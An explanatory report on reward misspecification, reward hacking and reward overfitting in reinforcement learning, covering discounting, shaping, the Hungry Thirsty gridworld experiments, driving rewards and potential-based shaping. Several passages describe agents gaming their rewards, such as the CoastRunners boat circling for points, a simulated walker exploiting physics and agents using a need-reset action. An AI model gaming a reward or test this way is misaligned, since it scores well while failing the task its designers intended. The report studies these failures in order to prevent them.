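# Reward misspecification and overfitting to environment configuration in reinforcement learning

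## Rewards, environments and training settings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists Go, chess, poker, StarCraft, the cooling of data centres and the fine-tuning of language models among the method's large successes.

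Reinforcement learning produces whatever behaviour raises the total reward under the training conditions. This can go wrong in two ways. The reward may not match what its designer wanted, or the reward, training settings or learned behaviour may suit one setup so closely that a small change spoils the result. Both problems may look like a robot doing the wrong thing, but fixing one often does not fix the other. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most work reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions, so many researchers never have to write one. Anyone who builds a system for real use has to supply a reward function, and the project's success can depend on it.

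### The training loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in some state, which in this simplified version is just its battery charge, high or low. It then takes an action, which can be searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one or, if the charge is low, going back to recharge. The environment returns a reward and a new state. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

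The dynamics are the probabilities of what happens after each action in each state. Searching with a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. Searching with a low charge drains the battery completely with probability 1 − β. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. In harder problems, such as those whose states are camera images, a neural network usually represents the policy.

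Training repeats a cycle in which the current policy runs in the environment, the computer records the states, actions and rewards, and the algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by larger total rewards become more likely. Many algorithms need only this record, not a formula for the dynamics, so any regularity in the record can shape the policy, including ones the designers didn't intend.

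Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors, and the computation of the reward. A stiffer joint or a slower camera therefore changes the environment, just as a new floor plan does. The environment configuration is the layout, physics, starting states and interface used in a given run.

### Return and the discount factor

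The agent's objective is the return, a sum over all the rewards still to come. Most work discounts that sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. A value below 1 also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery and three steps left in its day (the numbers are invented). Someone at the nearest desk is about to finish a drink. If the robot waits there, it gets one can on the first step and none afterwards. If it recharges and then drives to the kitchen, it gets three cans on the third step.

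| Plan | Rewards | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the desk | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recharge, drive, collect | 0, 0, 3 | 0.99² × 3 ≈ 2.94 | 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 |

With γ = 0.99, the trip to the kitchen is worth nearly three times as much as waiting, but with γ = 0.5, waiting is better. The office, the robot and the reward for a can are the same in both columns. Knox gives a simpler example, in which an agent chooses endlessly between a loop that gives a reward of 1 immediately and a loop that gives a reward of 2 one step later. The best choice changes at exactly γ = 0.5.

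Discount factors (γ) as low as 0.5 are unusual, but the choice among common values also matters. Driving software often takes ten steps a second. Knox calculates that, at this rate, a reward loses 90% of its value if it is 2.2 seconds away with γ = 0.9, 23 seconds away with γ = 0.99, or about four minutes away with γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, a collision a minute ahead therefore has almost no effect on the return.

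The discount and the reward also have to suit each other. In a puzzle from Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and never gets better at escaping. Every escape is worth 1 however long it takes, so the robot gains nothing by escaping quickly. A three-cell corridor with the goal at one end, an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows the effect of a discount. From the middle cell, a step towards the goal is worth 0.9 at γ = 0.9, and a step away followed by the walk back is worth about 0.73. At γ = 1 both are worth 1. A reward of −1 per step until the goal would also fix the maze robot's problem, without a discount.

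The discount factor γ is formally part of the problem. But as Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), people in practice pick the value that makes an algorithm workable, so γ behaves like a hyperparameter, a training setting that people choose. Knox recommends using two discount factors, one in the problem, which determines how good a policy really is, and one in the algorithm, which is no higher than the first. The algorithm's factor makes learning more stable but moves the training objective some distance from the true one.

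### Why designers use a proxy

The task metric, the measure of success a designer cares about, is often sparse. For example, a robot arm either puts a block in a box or does not, and the obvious reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. If random movements almost never put the block in the box, nearly every attempt earns 0, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was nowhere close. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that dense rewards, which give some signal at most steps, are often the only way to find such a goal within a practical training budget.

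So designers train on a proxy reward. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, describes the rewards that experts write by hand for current robotics benchmarks. Rewards in ManiSkill typically combine distance terms with a bonus for success. Those in HumanoidBench add up components such as object tracking, penalties for poor balance and closeness to the goal. Other proxies are used only because they are already available. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points, on the assumption that points reflected progress in the race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, so the agent could score without finishing the course, and it settled in a lagoon where it circled and hit the same three targets repeatedly.

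Shaping is the practice of adding reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Murphy illustrates the risk with a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. A theorem from 1999 identifies a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but Booth and colleagues describe ad hoc shaping as typically unsafe because it can change that policy.

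Sutton and Barto advise against shaping rewards. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since otherwise it may find a way to take pieces and still lose. In their words, the reward communicates "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is a reasonable account of what a reward should mean, but it is less helpful when an agent has never reached the goal. Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule by adding an exploration bonus to one agent's reward. Knox suggests a workable compromise, which is to write the unshaped reward first, keep any shaping in a separate function, and plot both during training. Few people do this. He and his colleagues closely examined eight papers on autonomous driving with shaped rewards, and none described the two separately.

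### Misspecification and hacking

A reward is misspecified when maximising it does not produce the behaviour the designer wants. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a stricter test, under which a proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. A proxy could fail this test by misordering two very bad outcomes, even if it ranks the right behaviour highest. The stricter test is still useful because training often stops well short of maximising the reward.

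Knox uses such orderings to find faults in a reward before any training. Suppose a reward gives +1 for each stretch of road covered and −1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes collects 4 − 1 = 3, while a car that stays parked collects 0, even though everyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and his colleagues could check in this way had the same fault. A reward can rank single outcomes correctly and still favor a policy that crashes often. If arriving earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

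Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward while doing badly on the task metric. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how a proxy reward can allow this, using a cleaning robot and three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second result twice as highly. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a policy that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. An incomplete reward is therefore not always dangerous. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the idea to single training updates, and counts an update as hacking if it raises the expected return under the training reward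 and lowers it under the intended reward.

Misspecification is a fault in the reward formula that exists before training starts, whereas reward hacking requires a policy that has found the fault. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, note that a poor algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and so end up closer to the designer's intent than a very good one. They also count the training environment as part of the specification. One simulated robot, meant to learn to walk, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Whether to attribute this to the reward or the simulator is partly a matter of convention, but the choice determines which one to repair.

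### What can fit one setup too closely

Designers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error. They write a candidate, choose an algorithm, train a policy, and edit the reward and retrain if the policy's behaviour looks wrong. Throughout this process, they test the reward with only one algorithm, one set of hyperparameters and one environment. Booth and colleagues call this combination a learning context, which includes everything needed for training except the reward. After many rounds of edits, the reward may work well only in that context, a problem known as reward overfitting. Someone who later keeps the reward but changes the algorithm or the learning rate can then get a much worse policy.

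Hyperparameters include the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy), the discount factor and often, according to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), the weights on shaping terms. A person or a program chooses them by trying many combinations and keeping the best. But training involves chance, which a number called the random seed controls, and a combination can come out best because it worked well with a few particular seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, warn of this and recommend using one set of seeds for tuning and another for testing. When hyperparameters are overfitted in this way, the agent learns poorly on a new seed or a new task. The return and the task metric are then usually both low, which helps to distinguish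 this failure from reward hacking, where the return is high and only the metric is low.

The algorithm fits the policy to the configuration in which it trains. If the can-collecting robot trained in an office where the kitchen was always on the left, it may have learned to turn left rather than to look for a kitchen. In a mirror-image office, it would then collect nothing, even though the reward of +1 per can is still correct and the training may have gone perfectly. This is policy overfitting, and it appears when the trained policy is used, without any new training run.

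### Retuning and retraining

Retuning changes the reward or the hyperparameters. Retraining runs the learning again, either from scratch or from an earlier policy. People sometimes speak of the two as one activity because retuning has no effect without retraining; a better reward function doesn't change a policy already installed on a robot. But retraining can help without retuning. The robot that turns left needs more training in offices with different layouts, and its reward can stay the same. The boat in the lagoon needs a different reward, because further training on the old one would at best make it circle more efficiently.

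Designing a reward by trial and error also takes more work than retraining alone. Each round includes a training run, and Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues note in *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives* that agents which learn to exploit their reward or environment often need several rounds. Someone also has to watch the result each time and judge it against something other than the reward. Retraining alone requires only computing time and experience of the new configuration.

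Retraining under new conditions without changing anything else is safe only if the old reward and training settings still suit those conditions. For example, a team that moves its robot to a new building and restarts training keeps a reward and hyperparameters chosen for the old one. Either may now be unsuitable, and the two problems may be linked. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) argues for tuning the two jointly because the best reward weights can depend on the hyperparameters, and vice versa.

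## The Hungry Thirsty gridworld: rewards tuned to one algorithm

A team that reuses a reward with a new algorithm needs to know how much the reward's past success depended on the old algorithm. Booth and colleagues measured this in Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld small enough for them to train agents on thousands of different rewards.

Hungry Thirsty is a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with some walls. Food sits in one corner and water in another, and neither moves while an agent trains. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Drinking works only at the water, and eating works only at the food when the agent is not thirsty. Eating satisfies hunger for one step. An agent that is not thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average. An episode has 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. To score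 well, the agent has to drink, walk to the food, eat until it is thirsty and walk back to the water.

Each reward function in these experiments depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define it. Booth and colleagues list them in the order of this table, where "fed" means that the agent has just eaten.

| State | Task metric used as the reward | Best reward found in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
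| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

### Rewards made to fit an agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced the task to study which reward suits a given agent. They start with an agent A, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole life. In Hungry Thirsty, fitness is the number of steps without hunger. The optimal reward is the one from which this particular agent learns to reach the highest fitness, averaged over the environments:

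r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that A produces while learning from r in one of the environments. The definition does not require r to resemble F.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. Each agent ran for 75,000 steps. Agents rewarded directly with the task metric did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the metric is never negative. The agent's estimates all started near zero, so a small penalty would make the actions it had tried look worse than the untried ones and push it to explore.

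The best reward also penalises thirst. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is thirsty as well, and performance peaked sharply at about that value. Rewards that penalised thirst too heavily kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

The optimal reward depends on A. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of an agent with limited abilities. On this view, designers should fit the reward to the agent, and doing so is harmless as long as the agent stays the same. It becomes a problem when someone publishes the reward or moves it to another project without that agent.

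### A definition of reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues adapt the usual definition of overfitting in machine learning, with rewards in place of models and learning contexts in place of data. Let M be the task metric, D the full range of learning contexts of interest, and D₁ the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward. A reward r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

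E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Each expression is the average task metric of policies trained with that reward in those contexts. So r₁ does better than r₂ in the contexts where the designer tuned it, but worse across the wider range.

Two rewards from the experiments fit this pattern. The table shows the number of steps without hunger, summed over 2,000 training episodes and averaged over 1,000 runs. The figures are midpoints of the published ranges.

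| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,100 | 9,900 | 54,500 |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 60,100 | 98,700 | 79,400 |

A score of 99,100 means about 50 steps without hunger per episode. If D weights these two contexts equally, the upper reward is overfitted to γ = 0.99. But if 70% of the contexts in D used γ = 0.99, the upper reward would score slightly higher than the lower one and would not count as overfitted relative to it. Anyone who calls a reward overfitted should therefore specify the range of contexts. Booth and colleagues also point out that their definition ignores the order in which people try contexts. After testing a reward with one algorithm, a practitioner is more likely to change a hyperparameter next than the algorithm.

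A reward can fail elsewhere for quite different reasons, which the definition does not distinguish. The upper reward in the table gives a hungry agent −0.1 per step if it is not thirsty but −0.05 if it is. At γ = 0.5, an agent that never drinks has a return of about −0.1. Suppose the food is five steps from the water, the shortest distance on the larger grid. An agent that drinks and then walks to the food loses about 0.19 on the way. The meal is worth about 1 on arrival but only 0.03 when discounted back to the water, so the total return is about −0.16. By this rough calculation, the agent goes hungry because never drinking has the highest return, and a better algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

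The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] has a different problem, which is probably slow learning. It scored about 94,300 at γ = 0.8 and 12,600 at γ = 0.99, although eating is the best policy at both values, since the agent avoids the loss of 1 per step only when it is neither hungry nor thirsty. A loss of 1 at every step adds up to a return of −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the value estimates start near zero, they have much further to fall at γ = 0.99 before the agent can tell a slightly better action from a worse one. Longer training or a different learning rate might help here, whereas the starving agent needs a different reward or discount.

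### Thousands of rewards under different settings

To find out how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed some that obviously taught the agent to stand at the water and drink, leaving 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward with three discount factors and two learning rates, ten times per setting. They ranked the rewards by score in each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

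The correlation (Kendall's tau) between reward rankings was 0.07 for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, 0.04 for 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 for 0.8 and 0.5. For learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, it was 0.11. A tau of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at γ = 0.99, it also beats it at γ = 0.8 only about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The top reward also differed between settings, which the researchers checked by running the leading rewards another 1,000 times. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the top reward in a setting beat a leading reward from another setting. In the two exceptions, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the top reward at γ = 0.99, did at least as well as the supposed winners at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. But its score fell from about 98,000 to 54,000 when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, so a reward that works well across several discount factors can still do much worse when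 the learning rate changes.

Comparing algorithms took more computing time, and Booth and colleagues used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in their study of experts. They trained each one with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN replaces Q-learning's table with a network, while A2C and PPO train a policy network directly, using an estimate of future returns. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, including the closely related Q-learning and DDQN, at −0.06. Only PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, at 0.25. A sample of 107 rewards is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of 0.1, but large enough to rule out a strong one.

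The task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C, although it did very poorly with Q-learning in 2009. Someone who had read only the 2009 result would have rejected it. The PPO and A2C agents trained for far longer, so the change of algorithm may not be the whole explanation.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] shows the most striking reversal. Over 5,000 episodes, it scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, which means the DDQN agents were fed for about 46 steps per episode, while the A2C agents ate about once every 47 episodes. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because the researchers picked this reward for its extreme results in ten runs. When they ran it 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap was about half as large, but still far too large to be chance.

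The same noise affects the correlations, because ten runs give only a rough score for each reward, which pushes a rank correlation towards zero even if the true orders agree. The correlations would be easier to interpret if they were compared with the correlation between two batches of runs with identical settings. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, found that results varied more between training runs than between its rewards. It recommends treating the whole run as the unit of comparison, since thousands of test examples from one run are still only one sample of the effect of training on a reward.

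Singh and colleagues tried several learning rates and exploration rates with each reward and kept the best result, whereas Booth and colleagues held these settings fixed. Some rewards that look bad at a learning rate of 0.25 would do better at a different one. Fixed settings are the right test for someone who plans to change only the algorithm, but the problem should be smaller for anyone who also retunes the hyperparameters.

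### Thirty experts write a reward

The large experiment took its rewards from a grid of numbers. People might choose more sensibly, so Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to train the best agent they could in an hour, choosing the reward, the algorithm and the hyperparameters. The participants had studied or used reinforcement learning at four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here means trained in the field, not necessarily experienced in industry. They knew the task metric and could watch their agents and plot the results. Those whose agents finished in the top ten received an extra $10.

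The first 12 participants struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the remaining 18 used the 4 × 4 grid. Each reward had to work wherever the food and water were. The researchers checked this with value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy from the known dynamics. Value iteration involves no trial-and-error learning, so any failure comes from the reward or its discount factor, not the training algorithm.

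When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right policy, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% were misspecified, even though the task had only four numbers to set and the designer could have copied the metric directly into the reward.

One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but usually not thirsty. It earns roughly 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.45 per step. The alternative is to fetch food, which on the 4 × 4 grid is three steps away in the easiest layouts and nine in the hardest because of the walls. A round trip looks approximately like this:

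| Part of the trip | Reward per step | Average steps, food 3 away | Average steps, food 9 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Walking out, not thirsty | 0.5 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Eating | 1 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Walking back, thirsty | −0.05 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Whole trip | 0.66 (near) or 0.42 (far) | 13.7 | 17.1 |

The average walks are shorter than three and nine steps because the agent sometimes becomes thirsty on the way and turns back. It has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps to the food without becoming thirsty. The calculation ignores discounting and slightly overcounts the last bite of each meal. A stricter count gives about 0.62 and 0.39, so the first value is still above 0.45 and the second is still below it.

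The best policy under this reward is to fetch food when it is nearby and to stay at the water when food is distant. Over 200 steps in the hard layout, staying earns slightly more reward than fetching food, about 90 compared with 83. But the agent that stays never eats and scores 0 on the task metric, while the one that fetches food scores about 45. A test in an easy layout would not reveal the fault, and retraining in a hard layout would only teach the agent to stay at the water. Changing the second number from 0.5 to 0 would remove the incentive to stay there. The dependence on layout is also an argument for the approach proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), in which the agent treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

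Most participants made the same kind of mistake. In their comments while working, 83% judged how good each state was by itself. One reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that hunger was less bad than thirst, and that both together were worst, and so wrote [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. This ranks the individual states sensibly, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time, and an agent that drinks forever at 0.3 per step collects more than one that gets an occasional 1 with long walks in between. Only 30% of participants mentioned this accumulation. One of them remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, but then submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which includes one.

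Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. To test for overfitting, the researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward each participant had tried. A participant counted as overfitting if any discarded reward scored at least 20,000 higher than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. One person discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

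The 68% is probably too high. A margin of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode, and the average for the DDQN reward above changed by more than 90,000 between its first ten runs and the later 30. With several discarded rewards and three algorithms per person, some would exceed the margin by chance. The test also leaves out the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it doesn't check the first inequality of the definition, that the submitted reward did better where its author tuned it. An alternative measure in the paper's appendix compares averages over the three algorithms, which is closer to the second inequality, and gives 11 of 24 participants, or 46%. The finding that 53% wrote invalid rewards is more reliable because it does not depend on noisy training runs.

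### Trial and error in ordinary practice

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two universities who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, so they took over a formula fitted to a learning context they may have known little about. When an agent stopped improving, 13 had changed the reward to help it along and 11 had changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters. Only two had evaluated a reward by scoring example trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). Most had watched trained agents or plotted their performance.

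The sample is small, and half the people in it worked on robots, but research on self-driving cars shows a similar pattern. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and found shaping in 13 of them. Some shaping terms rewarded the car for staying near the middle of its lane or penalised it for changing lanes, even though a lane change may be the safest response to an erratic driver. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had tuned them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

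The review also calculates how often a policy can crash before each reward favours staying parked. With the earlier rewards of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, driving and parking are equally good when the chance p of arriving satisfies 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours any policy that crashes on fewer than one trip in six over staying parked. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 55 km. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards that could be analysed this way allows about 2,000 times as many crashes as the review estimates for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

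Designers have a practical reason to use such lenient rewards. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the crash penalty is too large, the agent may learn not to drive at all. A designer who tunes by trial and error will lower the penalty until the car moves. The penalty then suits a poor driver, and it stays in the reward function after the driving improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty as an explicit, temporary form of shaping and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

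Booth and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a separate shaping term, or when an agent's behaviour shows designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted. They object to rewriting the task so that a particular algorithm does well on it, which also makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If researchers tune a reward with one algorithm and the score falls when they remove a component of that algorithm, the component may be useful, or the reward may have been fitted to the complete version. They recommend treating the training reward as a hyperparameter, retuning it for each algorithm and judging all of them by the reward that defines the task.

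Checking a reward before training is harder for real tasks than for a gridworld. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks. It describes some of these as impractical, because nobody can go through every situation in which a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour.

### Later evidence

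Hungry Thirsty is one toy task, and its simplicity could bias the results in either direction. Its rewards depend on only two facts about the agent, whereas a robot's reward may have a dozen terms, so designers had little room to shape the reward and overfit it. On the other hand, agents could already learn from the task metric, so designers could have avoided the problem by using it as the reward. In a task where random exploration never reaches the goal, an unshaped reward may not work with any algorithm, and a shaped reward that works with only one may be far better.

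No other group appears to have repeated the overfitting experiments. *LiveTune* (2023), a tool for changing parameters during training, uses the same gridworld only as a test case. The closest follow-up is *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the 4 × 4 grid, many of them taken from the earlier study. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by quality and picked the reward they thought would train the better agent. When they had only the rewards and the ranking, 55% did no better than chance. This supports the finding that trained people misjudge even rewards made up of four numbers.

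Muslimani and colleagues then added a score for how well each reward agrees with the ranking. Without ties, the score is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. A reward that orders five of six pairs correctly scores (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. With this score, the average rate of correct choices rose from 65% to 93%. The researchers took the ranking from the task metric, so they assumed a domain expert who makes no mistakes.

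Such a score can detect misspecification before anyone trains an agent, but it cannot detect every kind of reward overfitting. Two rewards can rank all trajectories in the same order and still differ in how quickly a given algorithm learns from them. To decide which reward in each pair was better, Muslimani and colleagues therefore averaged the results of three algorithms with several learning rates and exploration rates, so that one favorable combination could not determine the outcome.

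Evidence from other environments suggests that rewards and training settings interact, but more strongly in some cases than in others. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* mapped this interaction in LunarLander, a game in which a probe has to land quickly. For each pairing of one hyperparameter with one reward weight, it tested 100 values of each, with ten seeds per combination. The strength of the dependence varied from pair to pair. Tuning rewards and hyperparameters together clearly beat the baseline in two of four environments and was competitive in the other two.

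Some rewards do transfer between algorithms. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) developed extra reward terms and new state descriptions with the algorithm TD3, then used them unchanged with PPO and SAC, which both improved. This is encouraging for anyone who has to switch algorithms, but it does not rule out overfitting as defined in this report. The transferred additions worked better than no additions, but ones developed with PPO might have worked better still.

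*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies rewards that a program infers from someone's behaviour. It proves that, for a wide class of methods, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to transfer well to a different discount factor or different dynamics, even when the difference is small. Many rewards are compatible with the same behaviour, and those rewards can lead to different behaviour when conditions change. The proof doesn't cover hand-written rewards, but a designer who keeps editing a reward until the behaviour looks right has a similar problem, because good behaviour in one setting isn't enough to distinguish between the candidate rewards.

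The most recent work, Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), returns to the optimal rewards of 2009 and searches for rewards that help PPO agents in gridworlds with keys and doors. The three best candidates from an adaptive search all scored lower on new seeds, by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, much as the DDQN reward's score had fallen in its repeat runs. The winning reward still helped on a task not used in the search. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset the internal needs the reward measured. Taking this action earned reward without any progress on the task, and the average score on a familiar task fell from 0.83 to 0.14, although the algorithm, hyperparameters and reward formula were unchanged.

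## Mazes and new terrain: rewards carried into a changed environment

Some of the rewards that experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty taught the right behaviour only when the food was close to the water. A reward can also stop working because the environment has changed since someone tuned it. It may encode where each action used to lead, and so reward the agent for actions that now lead somewhere else. Or the new environment may contain something the designer never considered, and the reward formula gives it an arbitrary value. Retraining on the old reward doesn't help in either case. A policy can also fail in a new environment when its reward is still right, as happens in altered Atari games, but that is a different problem.

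### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The 1999 theorem on safe shaping is the work of Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. In their scheme, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that this extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof, which adds up the discounted extra rewards along a path from s₀ to s_T:

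(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The agent does not control its starting state, and the last state's term goes to zero as the path gets longer, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The argument does not depend on the dynamics, so it holds in any environment.

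This removes the problem of the football-playing agent that repeatedly touches the ball and lets go. If having the ball has a high potential, the agent gains reward when it touches the ball and loses reward when it lets go. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps in such a loop can still have a positive shaping reward. But the discounted total of the shaping rewards is the same for every policy, so no policy can raise its return by repeating the loop.

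Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other extra reward for moving between states changes the best policy in some environment, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics or the original reward therefore has no other safe option.

The theorem has limits even when the environment stays the same. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), it applies to tasks that go on forever or finish in a permanent end state. If a time limit ends the episode, the last potential term stays in the sum. With γ = 0.99 and 200 steps, γᵀ is about 0.13, so an agent can gain reward by being in a state with a very high potential when time runs out. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which an algorithm with limited training may not find.

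### The same shaping after the rooms swap places

A small maze shows what can happen when the dynamics change. From the start S, the action "right" leads to room R and "left" leads to room L. Leaving R gives a reward of 1 and leaving L gives 0, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, so the agent should go right. The designer sets the potential Φ to 2 at R and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping | Shaped reward |
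|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from S to R | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Left, from S to L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit from R | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Exit from L | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With shaping, going right returns 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9 and going left returns 0, the same as without shaping. Then someone rebuilds the maze so that right leads to L and left leads to R. The effect of this change depends on how the designer stored the shaped reward.

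| Situation | Return for right | Return for left | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 0.9 | 0 | R (correct) |
| Swapped maze, rewards stored per action | 1.8 | −0.9 | L (wrong) |
| Swapped maze, shaping recomputed from the states visited | 0 | 0.9 | R (correct) |

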